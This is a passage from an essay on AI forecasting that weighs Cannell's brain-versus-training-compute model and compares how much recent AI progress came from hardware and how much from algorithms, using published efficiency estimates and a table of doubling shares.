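In 2022 Cannell proposed a simpler model that used training compute alone. He multiplied the rate at which a brain or network computes by the time it spends learning, and argued that the result predicts how capable the brain or network becomes. He estimated that a honeybee's brain performs 10^17 operations while it matures, slightly fewer than AlexNet's training took. His estimates were 2 × 10^21 for a cat, 2 × 10^22 for a raven and 10^25 for a human by about the age of 30. GPT-3 fell between the raven and the human. He extrapolated the growth of training runs, expected AI to match people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032.

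The model explains why so many abilities appeared when they did, and its forecast could still prove correct, but it is less precise than its figures suggest. Cannell put the brain at about 10^14 synaptic operations per second, then counted each as 100 FLOPS, because only a few synapses are active at any moment while a GPU computes every connection. Without that conversion, a human lifetime comes to 10^23 operations, which GPT-3 had already passed. He also ranked the animals and programs by judgement. Elephants and some whales don't fit the model well, given their very large brains and long lives. He attributed this to fewer neurons in the cortex, shorter childhoods or poorer surroundings for learning. These explanations are reasonable, but because they were added after the fact, the animals that do fit are weaker evidence for the model.

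OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, according to outside estimates, which is more than Cannell's figure for a human. Cannell expected the chance of AGI to rise only gradually as projects passed that level, so this doesn't refute him.

### Hardware and algorithms since 2020

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. A training run below 10^26 operations uses less than five times the number estimated for GPT-4, yet the models of 2026 can do far more than GPT-4. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

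Published estimates of the algorithmic gain differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put it at about sixfold a year. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model-building recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained networks on different combinations of the two. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

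The share of progress that belongs to algorithms can be compared by counting doublings:

| Growth in computing power per year | Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Algorithms' share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold (Epoch AI, training) | 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 33% |
| 3.6-fold (Epoch AI, training) | 3.0-fold (Epoch AI) | 46% |
| 2.5-fold (Epoch AI, chips sold) | 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 66% |

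The last row uses Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. This measures the industry's new capacity, not the size of one training run, so the row is only a rough comparison. Depending on the figures chosen, algorithms account for between a third and two thirds of recent progress.

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale of the experiments. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per network, about a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help large networks a lot but small ones little or not at all. Small experiments therefore miss some of the gain. Such innovations are also partly a product of hardware, because nobody could have noticed their value before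 large runs were possible.

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Scaling laws, the usual formulas relating loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

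One explanation for the jump is an algorithmic breakthrough. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposed a more mundane one that METR should have included. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once, which amounts to a small hardware overhang. The published losses fit both explanations, and choosing between them would require knowing how much computation each model took.

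Loss also does not reflect an important part of recent progress because, as Kaplan noted, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index of capabilities began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. These models use more computation per answer, so they too combine a new method with more hardware.

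### Why one history cannot isolate hardware

Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. A training run of 10^26 operations uses 200 million times as much compute as AlexNet's. One NVIDIA B200 has about 1,500 times the peak speed of the GTX 580 used for AlexNet, partly because it uses 16-bit arithmetic. The remaining factor of about 130,000 comes from using more chips for longer. At AlexNet's efficiency, the run would take about 16,000 B200s three months.

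Companies bought those chips because earlier models had worked well. Forecasters using the formula common around 2010 took the number of machines from a purchase order, and few tried to predict it. That number grew faster than chip speed, partly because the algorithms worked. Training data also grew, from about a million photographs for AlexNet to hundreds of billions of tokens for GPT-3. Those tokens existed because people had spent decades writing on the internet.

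Money, data, algorithms and hardware all grew or improved together, so a graph of AI progress against computing power would look much the same whether hardware was the main cause or one of several necessary conditions. Shulman pointed to better evidence, such as running old programs on new computers and observing what happened when GPUs suddenly became available for general computing. Experiments with old programs show how much each ingredient contributes to an existing program, but they cannot show which algorithms people would have invented on slower machines, or whether investors would have paid for 16,000 GPUs without a success like AlexNet.

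The effects of computing power and algorithmic progress are becoming harder to separate. If Cotra is right that AI now speeds up AI research, companies are using computing power to produce algorithms, and some of the algorithmic progress measured in the next retrospective will have come from running more chips.
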